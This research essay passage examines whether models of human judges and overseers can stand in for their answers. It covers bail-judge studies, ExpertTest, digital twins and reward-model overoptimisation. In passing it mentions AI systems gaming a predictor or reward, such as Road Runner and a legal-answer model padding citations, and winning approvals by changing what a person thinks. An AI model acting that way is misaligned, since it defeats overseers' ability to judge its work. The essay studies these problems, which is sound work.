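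Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling a typical psychologist, because their random errors partly cancelled out. A model of the averaged ratings was slightly less accurate than the averaged ratings themselves. This matters for the water committee, because pooling five independent opinions already removes some of the error that a model would remove. Goldberg thought modelling might still help with small groups, but he had no firm evidence.

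Neither method removes a mistake that everyone shares. If all the psychologists gave too much weight to the same score, so would their average and every model of them. The formula based on real diagnoses could correct for this, which is probably partly why it did better than almost all the others.

### Where the advantage shrinks or reverses

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to forecasting share prices. On average, a model's accuracy was 0.07 higher than that of the person it modelled, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. In their task-by-task results, the models were more accurate than the judges in 35 tasks, equally accurate in 6 and less accurate in 11, although they give the first figure as 42 in their text.

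The average gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the experts' confidence interval included zero. It isn't clear that expertise explains the gap, because few studies gave experts and novices the same task. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error in a subset of 44 tasks, the estimated gains rose to 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices, reversing the order.

In some tasks, people clearly did better than their models. In one study, clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests, and their accuracy was 0.14 to 0.19 higher than the models'. In another study of the same kind of judgment, the models' accuracy was 0.05 higher. In four weather forecasting tasks, there was no difference.

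An earlier review, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), offers some explanations. It covered 259 sets of conditions from 78 papers, many of them laboratory experiments. Average accuracy was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for their models, though the 0.64 was calculated from the lens model rather than measured on new cases. The models' advantage was smaller when people had more expertise or a chance to learn the task, and when the recorded facts overlapped.

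It was also smaller when people had to find or assess the relevant facts themselves. C averaged 0.13 in those studies, compared with 0.03 when the experimenter supplied the facts. Karelaia and Hogarth think people were using information that the researchers' models left out. An engineer who inspects a plant also gathers facts firsthand, while one who reads a table of measurements is closer to Goldberg's psychologists.

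### The predicted judge in New York's courts

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on a larger scale, using court records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a released defendant would fail to appear in court.

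They trained one model to predict missed court dates and another to predict whether a judge would release a given defendant. The second model, which they call the predicted judge, is a form of bootstrapping. It learned only from judges' decisions, not from who later came to court.

This is hard to test because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, but the records don't mention tattoos. The young defendants who were released would then look fairly safe in the records. Anyone who assumed that the jailed ones were similar would underestimate the risk of releasing them.

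To get around this, the researchers compared different ways of jailing more people:

1. Within a given courthouse, month and day of the week, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so different judges see similar defendants. The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency.
2. They took the defendants whom the most lenient group had released, about 83% of that group's cases. The records show whether these people came to court.
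3. From these defendants, they selected the ones whom the predicted judge was most likely to jail, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group.
4. They removed the selected defendants' missed court dates from the total and compared the result with what the stricter group had actually achieved.

The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group, and missed court dates were 9.9% lower. Both models would have done better:

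| Who chooses the extra defendants to jail | Reduction in missed court dates from jailing 6.6 points more | Extra jailing needed for a 9.9% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The actual judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| The predicted judge | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| The model of missed court dates | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

Some of the predicted judge's advantage could have come from averaging over many judges, as with Goldberg's 29 psychologists. The researchers therefore built a separate model of each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases, and these models also did better than the actual judges. In national data on about 151,000 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties, a predicted judge again did better than the actual judges.

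When a judge departed from the model's prediction, something missing from the records must have made the difference, such as the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that these "unobservables create noise, not signal." Judges may well have learned something useful from seeing defendants in person, but by this account it helped their decisions less than the other unrecorded influences hurt them.

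The comparison could still be biased if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risky defendants from unrecorded signs, because both models start from the people those judges released. To check, the researchers trained a model on those defendants and used it to predict how often defendants released by stricter judges would miss court. If the lenient judges had this skill, the predictions should have been too low, but they were about right.

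The judges may also have had aims other than preventing missed court dates. A judge might knowingly release a risky defendant who would otherwise lose a job, and the study would count this as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues couldn't test this directly because their data didn't cover jobs or families. They point instead to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which judges who received guidelines based on predicted risk changed their decisions to match the guidelines more often. That suggests the judges hadn't already been deciding as they wished, although some may have deferred to the guidelines because they were official.

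Later work looks at how judges differ. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), the economist Ashesh Rambachan tested whether accurate predictions of risk could explain a judge's decisions, allowing for a wide range of aims and private information. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. More judges may make such mistakes, but the test doesn't rule out that the rest had good reasons for their decisions. A minority may even improve on a model. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 10% of judges did better than an algorithm when they overrode it.

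### Rare knowledge and missing outcomes

The psychologists and the New York judges decided many similar cases whose outcomes researchers could measure. Under those conditions, the part of their answers that a model couldn't predict was mostly error. This is good evidence for using predictions in routine decisions of the same kind, such as the water system's everyday valve adjustments.

It is much weaker evidence about a rare case in which the human knows something decisive. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions about closing plants, the engineer makes 150 ordinary mistakes that each do 1 unit of harm, while her model makes only 100. In one other case, she has seen a cracked pipe and refuses a closure that would do 500 units of harm. The model has no information about the crack and approves the closure. The model is right in 899 cases and she is right in 850, but its mistakes do 600 units of harm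 and hers do 150.

A study that measured only accuracy would favour the model. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge a related limit of the lens model, which implicitly treats equal errors in opposite directions as equally bad. Even a study that took the consequences of errors into account could miss a rare problem, because a sample of 861 cases has about a 42% chance of including no instance of something that happens once in 1,000.

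Researchers can build a bootstrapping model without measuring outcomes, but they need outcomes to show that it does better than the person. Goldberg proposed the method for settings where nobody knows the outcomes, tested it where they were known, and thought it reasonable to assume that the result would carry over. Bootstrapping is least needed in the settings where researchers can verify it, because a model trained on the outcomes themselves usually does even better, as it did in both Goldberg's data and the New York courts.

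Some decisions may have no outcome that settles who was right. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law made it depend on a prediction. They warn against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges also weigh factors that nobody measures, such as retribution and remorse. The water committee faces a similar decision if it must choose which of two districts will lose its supply during a repair. A model of the committee would probably choose more consistently, but no later event could show whether its choices were better when they differed from the committee's votes.

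## Testing whether people know something the AI cannot predict

In Goldberg's data and in New York's courts, models of people were usually more accurate than the people themselves. But a person can have useful information and still be less accurate than a model, because she uses the rest of what she knows poorly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a statistical test that can detect private knowledge even in an expert who is often wrong.

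### A less accurate expert who knows more

Their example starts with an outcome Y that depends on two facts and some noise:

Y = X + U + noise.

The algorithm has only X, so its best prediction is X. The expert sees both X and U but counts each only as +1 if it is positive or −1 if it is negative. She then adds the two and makes some random errors. Alur and colleagues show that the algorithm can be much more accurate than she is, even though her answer contains information about U that no algorithm could get from X.

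Suppose that Y is the harm from closing a water plant, with negative numbers for closures that do good. The records (X) contribute 3 or −3. The state of the pipes (U), which only the engineer has seen, contributes 1 or −1. Without any noise, the possible cases are:

| Records (X) | Pipes (U) | True harm | Algorithm's answer | Engineer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
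| −3 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −2 |

The algorithm is always off by 1 and the engineer is always off by 2, so replacing the algorithm with the engineer would double the error. But anyone who has both the records and her answer can work out the harm exactly. For example, if the records contribute 3, an answer of 2 means the harm is 4, and an answer of 0 means it is 2.

Suppose a second engineer never looks at the pipes and adds or subtracts 1 at random, giving each answer as often as the first engineer does. An AI that has only the records is equally uncertain about both engineers' answers, so someone can tell the engineers apart only by comparing their answers with what happened.

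### Swapping the experts' answers

The test, called ExpertTest, starts from the null hypothesis that the expert adds nothing to the recorded facts. If Ŷ is her answer, this is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that someone who already knows X learns nothing more about the outcome from her answer. If that is true, two cases with the same recorded facts could trade answers, and on average the answers would be no less accurate. The test checks this as follows:

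1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, flip a coin, and if it comes up heads, swap the expert's two answers.
3. Measure the total error of the answers after the swaps.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the swapped answers have a smaller error than the real ones, with ties broken at random.

The share of repetitions in which the swapped answers do better is, in effect, the p-value. If that share is very small, the expert's answers fit their own cases better than they fit other cases with matching records, so she is probably using something outside the records. Skilful use of the recorded facts could raise C, the lens model's measure of what a judge adds to a weighted sum, but it can't produce a low p-value here if the paired cases have identical records.

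For yes-or-no decisions, most swaps change nothing, because the expert gave both cases the same answer or both cases had the same outcome. Only the other pairs are informative, and it takes at least four of them, all in the expert's favour, to bring the p-value below 0.05. If an engineer sees a decisive crack once in 1,000 decisions, the test would need about 4,000 of her decisions to detect her knowledge, and a matching case for each crack. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that a person knows nothing of value, especially if her knowledge rarely matters.

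### Doctors in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. A doctor decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. The researchers compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. They counted patients as needing admission if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

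The doctors were slightly less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients and made the right decision 55% of the time. A rule that admits everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and it would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%. A rule with a cut-off of 7 would have been right 79% of the time but would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission.

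ExpertTest gave the doctors more credit. In all the pairs below, the two patients had identical values for all nine facts.

| Pairs | Swaps that make the doctors less accurate | Swaps that make them more accurate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |

Of the 1,000 pairs, 44 were informative, and in 42 of these the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other one home. This is strong evidence that they were using something the score leaves out. It may have been whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can worsen bleeding and which a doctor can ask about. But in the other 956 pairs, swapping the decisions made no difference, so whatever the doctors knew seldom affected whether their decisions were right.

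Part of the result could also come from admission itself, since a patient in a hospital bed is more likely to get treatment. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decides on the treatment, and that their data include patients who went home and came back. Both facts reduce the problem but may not remove it.

The test can't be used at all without known outcomes, so it would not help with the water committee's choice between two districts.

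### Advisers who change the outcome

Unlike a doctor's prediction, a college adviser's advice is supposed to change what happens. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted ExpertTest to this situation. Five advisers at Georgia State University had logged their meetings with students and recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention they made, such as correcting a class schedule. The researchers paired students who were similar when they enrolled and swapped their recorded interventions. The analysis covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

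Five of the 20 kinds of intervention were linked to later grades or re-enrolment in ways the enrolment data did not explain. Those five made up 67% of the advisers' interventions. But an intervention that helps every student equally would also leave such a link, so the link does not prove that the advisers knew something the data lacked. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on records, actions and outcomes can never show whether they did without further assumptions.

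The direction of the links also doesn't show whether the advice affected the outcomes. Three of the five interventions were associated with lower grades, which could mean that the advice did harm or that the advisers had found students who were already struggling. Recommending a schedule was associated with re-enrolment, perhaps because students who plan to come back ask about next term's classes.

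The researchers therefore read the advisers' notes, which did contain some private knowledge. One student had a health condition and needed classrooms close together, and another had no permanent home. However, the most common reason for telling a student to make an appointment was that the student had missed one or never booked one, which any university could record. The comparison also gave the algorithm only what the university knew at enrolment, so even a bad grade from the previous term counted as information it lacked.

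### How much the human and the AI both know

Whether a person's knowledge is private depends on what data the AI has. If a hospital gives its AI each patient's list of medicines, the doctors lose any advantage they had from asking patients about blood thinners, even though they know as much as before. A developer who adds a data source therefore needs to run the test again.

The test also gets harder to run as the AI gets more data, because fewer cases match on all of it. Alur and colleagues suggest that X can instead be the AI's prediction, so that each pair consists of two cases the AI rates as equally risky. But a low p-value may then mean either that the expert knows something outside the AI's data or that the AI is using its data badly, a problem that a better model could fix without asking anyone.

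*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* assumes that a person and an AI each know some of the facts in a common pool. It defines their overlap as the share of the AI's facts that the person also knows. If the AI improves by learning more facts at random from the same sources, this share stays about the same.

The person's own contribution still shrinks as the AI uses more of the facts within its reach. Suppose there are 100 such facts, and a doctor knows 20 of them plus 5 that she learned by examining the patient. If the AI uses 50 of the 100, she will know about 10 of those, and she has 15 facts that it lacks. If it uses all 100, she still knows 20% of the facts it uses, but she has only 5 that it lacks. The AI can't get those 5 by making better use of its present sources, although a new camera or sensor might provide them. An AI's access to information is therefore probably a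 better guide than its benchmark scores to whether human answers will stay useful.

Two opinions are worth much more when they rest on different evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the probability that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI use separate evidence and both flag the patient, the probability rises to 83.1%.

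But if both read the same scan and always make the same mistakes, the second flag adds no information, and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who overlooked this, a mistake known as correlation neglect, would think it was 83.1%. In the paper's model, correlation neglect can lead a person advised by a weak AI to decide worse than she would have alone. Similarly, an overseer's approval is weak confirmation if she has only the AI's own summary of a case, even if she and the AI are both usually right.

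### Judges who override a risk score

Even people who have private knowledge may not use it well. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. Before deciding, each judge saw a report with a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. The judges went against 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of the recommendations to detain.

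The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone did not make a judge look worse. As in the New York study, which judge heard a case was largely random, so they could estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released by extrapolating from judges who release almost everyone.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% (with a standard error of 14 percentage points) did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%.

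The share of judges who did better than the algorithm fell from 10% to 5% with a stronger algorithm that used the same inputs. The drop is within the margin of error, but it may mean that some judges were making up for the first algorithm's poor use of its data rather than adding knowledge of their own.

To see what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who almost certainly did worse than the algorithm with the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used. The researchers then modeled each group's decisions, much like the predicted judge in the New York study. The better group did better than the model of its own decisions, while the weaker group did worse than its model. So the part of the judges' decisions that the models could not predict was mostly knowledge in the better group and mostly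 error in the weaker one, as with the two engineers.

Recent news caused some of the errors. After police arrested another defendant, who was out awaiting trial, for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over their next few shifts, while the better judges barely changed. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race and other demographic facts.

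The better judges' advantage may not last, because a language model could read the same report they did. Judges in this city generally made up their minds from the report, before they spoke to the defendant. Much of the information they had and the algorithm lacked, such as the details of the charge or a note that the defendant was homeless, was therefore already in writing.

It is also hard to tell in advance which judges to trust. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who was in the better group, though former police officers were less likely to be in it. Past results were more useful. If a judge's early cases suggested a misconduct rate 1 percentage point above the algorithm's, the later rate averaged 0.69 points above it. But most estimates for individual judges were too noisy to rely on, even with an average of about 600 cases each.

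These results don't show that 90% of the judges knew nothing useful, because they only measure how the judges did when they made the final decision. In the water example, the engineer would also do worse than the algorithm if her answer replaced its answer, even though the two combined are exactly right. Some of the judges who did worse may also have had information that could have helped if it had been combined with the algorithm's answers in a better way.

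### Finding the cases where people know better

An AI that usually acts on predictions has to work out when a human's answer would be better than its own. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with 1,886 questions, ranging from science problems to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and about 420 online workers answered the questions. On 8.9% of them, most people were right and the AI was wrong.

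On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time. If the 8.9% figure also holds for these questions, someone who always knew when to use the human answer would have been right about 78% of the time. The best rule the researchers found reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the true gain could be zero.

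All the rules relied on confidence. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and rated how sure it was, and the researchers adjusted these ratings to match its record on other questions. The simplest rule used the human answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and it reached 69.2%. The rules that reached 69.3% also used the people's confidence, so they can be applied only after people have answered. An AI therefore can't use them to decide which questions it could skip asking people.

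The rules gained so little mainly because the AI was usually much better than the people, and because its confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. Its confidence was least informative for deception. When a transcript that GPT-5-mini judged correctly was compared with one it got wrong, the model was more confident about the first only about half the time, no better than chance.

People also had the most to add on deception. In one set of transcripts, their majority answer was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the AI. People tended to notice when an assistant was coaxing a user into giving away information, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. A designer could send possible coaxing to people and leave suspicious links to the AI. But the researchers found this pattern by looking through the results of a small set, so it needs testing on new cases.

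Using the AI's confidence to choose between its answer and people's worked better for questions that people could answer with a web search, raising accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This 1.6-point gain matches the one Jain and colleagues found in fact-checking. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, and people's majority answer was right 35.2% of the time. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would have given 53.3% accuracy, but the best threshold rule reached 41.8%.

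Some of the gap between these rules and perfect choice comes from lucky guesses, which no rule could exploit. Someone flipping a coin would be right on about half of the yes-or-no questions the AI gets wrong, so the 8.9% overstates how often people knew something. A version of ExpertTest could separate luck from knowledge by comparing questions on which the AI gave the same answer with the same confidence, and checking whether people's answers were still correlated with the correct answers.

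The results might be different with other people or another AI. The online workers were not experts in the subjects, and experts would probably have corrected more of the AI's mistakes. A stronger model would have made fewer mistakes for people to correct.

An AI can also choose the right case but ask the wrong questions about it. In another part of the study, GPT-5-mini broke each problem into smaller questions, answered the ones it was sure of and passed the rest to people. One transcript showed an AI tutor trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned it into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method got all 17 deception cases in the test wrong, while the majority of people had been right on 9 of them without it.

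Christiano's coin decides when to consult a person, regardless of how confident the AI is. If the AI made ten million decisions and consulted people on 100 of them, and people knew better in 8.9% of cases, the developer would expect to find about nine such cases. That might be enough to show that people know something the AI doesn't. The other 890,000 or so would go unnoticed unless those nine had something in common that the AI could recognise.

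## How accurate the predictions are and what keeps them accurate

Replacing an overseer's answer with a prediction depends on the prediction being accurate. Researchers have measured how well AI predicts individual people, mostly in surveys and psychology experiments rather than with overseers, because they can ask thousands of people the same questions and then ask them again.

### Asking people twice

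A digital twin is a language model set up to answer as a particular person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 Americans. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and filled in surveys. The study's current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The twins predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. Two weeks later the participants answered the same questions again.

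| Source of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Twin that knows only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin that knows the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin that knows the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

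The best twin's accuracy of 72.8% is 92% of the rate at which people agree with themselves. Researchers often report accuracy as a ratio of this kind, but always guessing the most common answer already scores 75% on it. The twin covers two thirds of the gap between that guess and people's agreement with themselves (13.5 of 20.2 points), which is a more informative measure.

A predictor can be more accurate than a person is consistent, although people's own consistency is often treated as a ceiling. Suppose an engineer approves a certain kind of request 90% of the time and rejects the rest through random error. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time, while a predictor that always predicts approval will be right 90% of the time. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) adds that some people change their minds between the two surveys,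 so retests understate how reliably they answer. The 79.5% is therefore a guide to how much random error the answers contain.

The twins did worse when people had money at stake. In five economic games, the best-informed twin's predictions were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. An approval is more like a choice with consequences than an opinion, so this result may be more relevant to oversight.

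In a harder test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the people's and twins' answers to new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy was 100% minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a percentage of the scale. The twins scored 74.8%, twins given only demographic facts 74.6%, a model given no information about the person 73.4%, and random answers 62.9%. So about 88% of the twins' improvement over random answers required no information about the person. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20.

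An earlier test of such twins reported 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, but it didn't compare the twins to a model given less information. Park and colleagues got a better result, probably in large part because they used a newer model and asked questions closer to what people had discussed in their interviews. An overseer's decision about an unusual proposal seems more like the new questions in Peng and colleagues' test than like those questions.

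### Predicting the next choice

Other models learn from what people do in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts each choice from the instructions and everything the person has done so far in the session. For people who were not in its training data, it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice they made. Before this training, the model assigned 56%, and psychologists' specialised models assigned 57%.

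These figures don't include a retest, but Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, offer another way to estimate the ceiling on accuracy. They trained fourteen much smaller models on the same data. The models predicted new people's choices almost equally well, and some matched Centaur. If extra size no longer helps, the remaining error may be mostly random, although it could also come from patterns this kind of training can't learn. On 18 new experiments, the typical probability the models gave to a person's actual choice fell from about 60% to between 36% and 45%, and larger models did clearly better. The new experiments may have been harder, but accuracy on familiar tasks is evidently a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

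Giving a model a few facts about a person does little to improve its predictions. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), models were given the age, nationality, education and questionnaire results of participants in hundreds of experiments, and their predictions hardly changed. The paper also found that the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people. Training for prediction can reverse some of this decline. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the model Chiron got 50.4% of individual answers right across 29 kinds of behaviour, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for general-purpose frontier models.

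### AI raters and human raters

AI looks more accurate when it rates work that experts have also rated. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges and five experts scored the same 135 examples for three qualities. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The AI judges' kappa with the experts' pooled labels was 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an AI judge agreed with the consensus of 16 experts better than the experts agreed with one another.

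*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) explains that that comparison favours the AI because averaging the experts' scores removes much of their random error from the answer the AI has to match. Suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.5 because each score is half signal and half noise. A seventeenth expert, no better than the rest, would correlate at about 0.69 with the average of the other 16. A fair test holds out one human at a time and compares both that person and the AI with the remaining humans.

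Agreement also depends on which trait the raters are judging. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of 300 samples of AI behaviour. The correlation was 0.60 for how guarded a sample was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. It rose substantially after the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 AI models.

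### A group's average and one person's answer

Averaging across people hides the errors that matter when an AI has to predict one person. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used digital twins of individual people to repeat 12 experiments, each comparing two groups of people. In one experiment, describing the options differently changed people's choices by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' choices by 0.94, a fairly good match. But within each group, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003, so another person's twin from the same group would have predicted someone's answer about as well as their own twin did. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

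The reverse also happened in the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, where the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) similarly found that prompts which improved predictions of individuals could make the predicted spread of opinion less accurate.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes part of the cause. Twins are easier to predict from a short profile than the people they represent, so the twins tend to give the typical answer for someone with that profile. A model of the typical engineer can be exactly right that engineers approve 97% of valve changes and still be unable to identify the 3% they would refuse.

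### Accuracy when refusals are rare

Such a model would also score 97% by predicting approval every time. Suppose an overseer would refuse 300 of 10,000 requests, and consider three predictors:

| When it predicts a refusal | Refusals foreseen | Approvals mistaken for refusals | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| Only when nearly certain | 30 | 0 | 97.3% |
| When a refusal is fairly likely | 200 | 400 | 95% |

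The predictor with the lowest accuracy is probably the most useful. If the AI asks the overseer whenever this predictor expects a refusal, it asks 600 times and wrongly goes ahead in 100 cases. With the most accurate predictor, it asks 30 times and wrongly goes ahead in 270 cases. The useful measures are the share of refusals a predictor foresees and the number of false alarms it raises in doing so.

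Language models may be especially bad at predicting refusals that look unreasonable. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave digital twins a standard vaccination scenario in which about 45% of people typically refuse. Twins built on five different models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Park and colleagues also found that twins played the economic games more rationally than people did, and that more information about each person didn't help.

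The water system's record of 300 correct predictions also looks weaker now. If the committee refuses one proposal in 100, about three of those votes were refusals. A predictor that misses 63% of refusals would still have a 5% chance of predicting all three. So the record shows that the AI can predict approvals, but not whether it can predict most refusals.

### After the human stops answering

A predictor that correctly predicts most refusals today may not do so next year, because people and the decisions they face change. Telling the predictor about the changes may not be enough to keep it accurate. Zhang and Ma tested digital twins on data from repeated surveys of the same people during the COVID-19 pandemic. They varied whether the models were given the date, the state of the pandemic and recent events. The models usually recognised this information, but it barely affected how well they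 predicted. One model's accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 77.0% throughout.

The predictor can also change if its developer moves it to a newer language model. Binz and colleagues found that base models, which have had no assistant training, became better at predicting people from one generation to the next. But the accuracy lost through assistant training also grew, from 0.02 standard deviations in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, but they mean a better assistant isn't necessarily a better predictor.

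Once predictions replace the human's votes, there are no new votes to test the predictions against, and a developer who retrains the predictor on its own log trains it to repeat its own past predictions. Even if a human sees every predicted refusal, they won't see the cases they would have refused but the predictor marked as approvals.

Suppose the predictor in the last row of the table goes into use, and corrosion in the pipes then doubles the number of requests the overseer would refuse, from 300 to 600. If the predictor still flags the same 600 requests, and the overseer would refuse the same 200 of them, the number of refusals it misses rises from 100 to 400. The log doesn't change, because the overseer sees the same requests as before and gives the same answers.

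Old answers can't fully make up for missing new ones. Wang and colleagues estimated the error in the twins' predictions for one group of people and used it to correct the predictions for another. They caution that this can't establish accuracy in the second group, whose members never answered the questions. A correction based on last year's committee's answers has the same weakness if the members or the pipes have changed since.

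### Optimising against the predictor

A predictor also becomes less accurate when another system searches for whatever it rates highly. The agent in *Road Runner* that waited for the Coyote found such a mistake by accident, and a system that optimises hard finds them more reliably. (A system can also get more approvals by changing what the person thinks, which a better predictor would not prevent.)

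Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in older language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so a large "gold" model played the human. Smaller models learned to predict its preferences from up to 90,000 comparisons. In the simplest version, called best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the predictor picks the one it rates highest. The gold model's score for that answer, measured from the average answer, follows

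R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from ordinary answers. α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the predictor's mistakes erode that gain. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

Suppose the water system drafts n repair plans and submits the one with the highest predicted committee score, using the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.3. The real committee's score for the submitted plan peaks at 0.83 with 43 drafts. It falls to 0.66 with 1,000 drafts, and with about 180,000 the plan is no better than an average draft. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

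The fall in the true score suggests that predictors make worse mistakes on unusual answers, which heavy optimisation favours. Random error alone wouldn't cause it. If the predictor's score were the true score plus independent bell-curve noise, picking the highest score would select partly for luck, so the true score would rise more slowly than the predicted one, but it would never fall.

Later work shows that the curve can take other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true score may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. A predictor that rates every plan one point too high does no harm, because it still ranks the plans correctly. The decline can also start early, as *Better Call Reward* (2026) found with a model training on legal questions. Its accuracy on a small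 test set fell from 50% to 33% within the first tenth of training, while the reward rose. By the end, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link the safe amount of optimisation to the number of human answers. In their model, the true gain over ordinary behaviour is at most

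σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality among possible responses, K is how far the system may depart from its ordinary behaviour, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may exploit the predictor's errors. More human answers help, but slowly. If all responses are relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the same square-root pattern fitted the results closely, though an AI again played the human.

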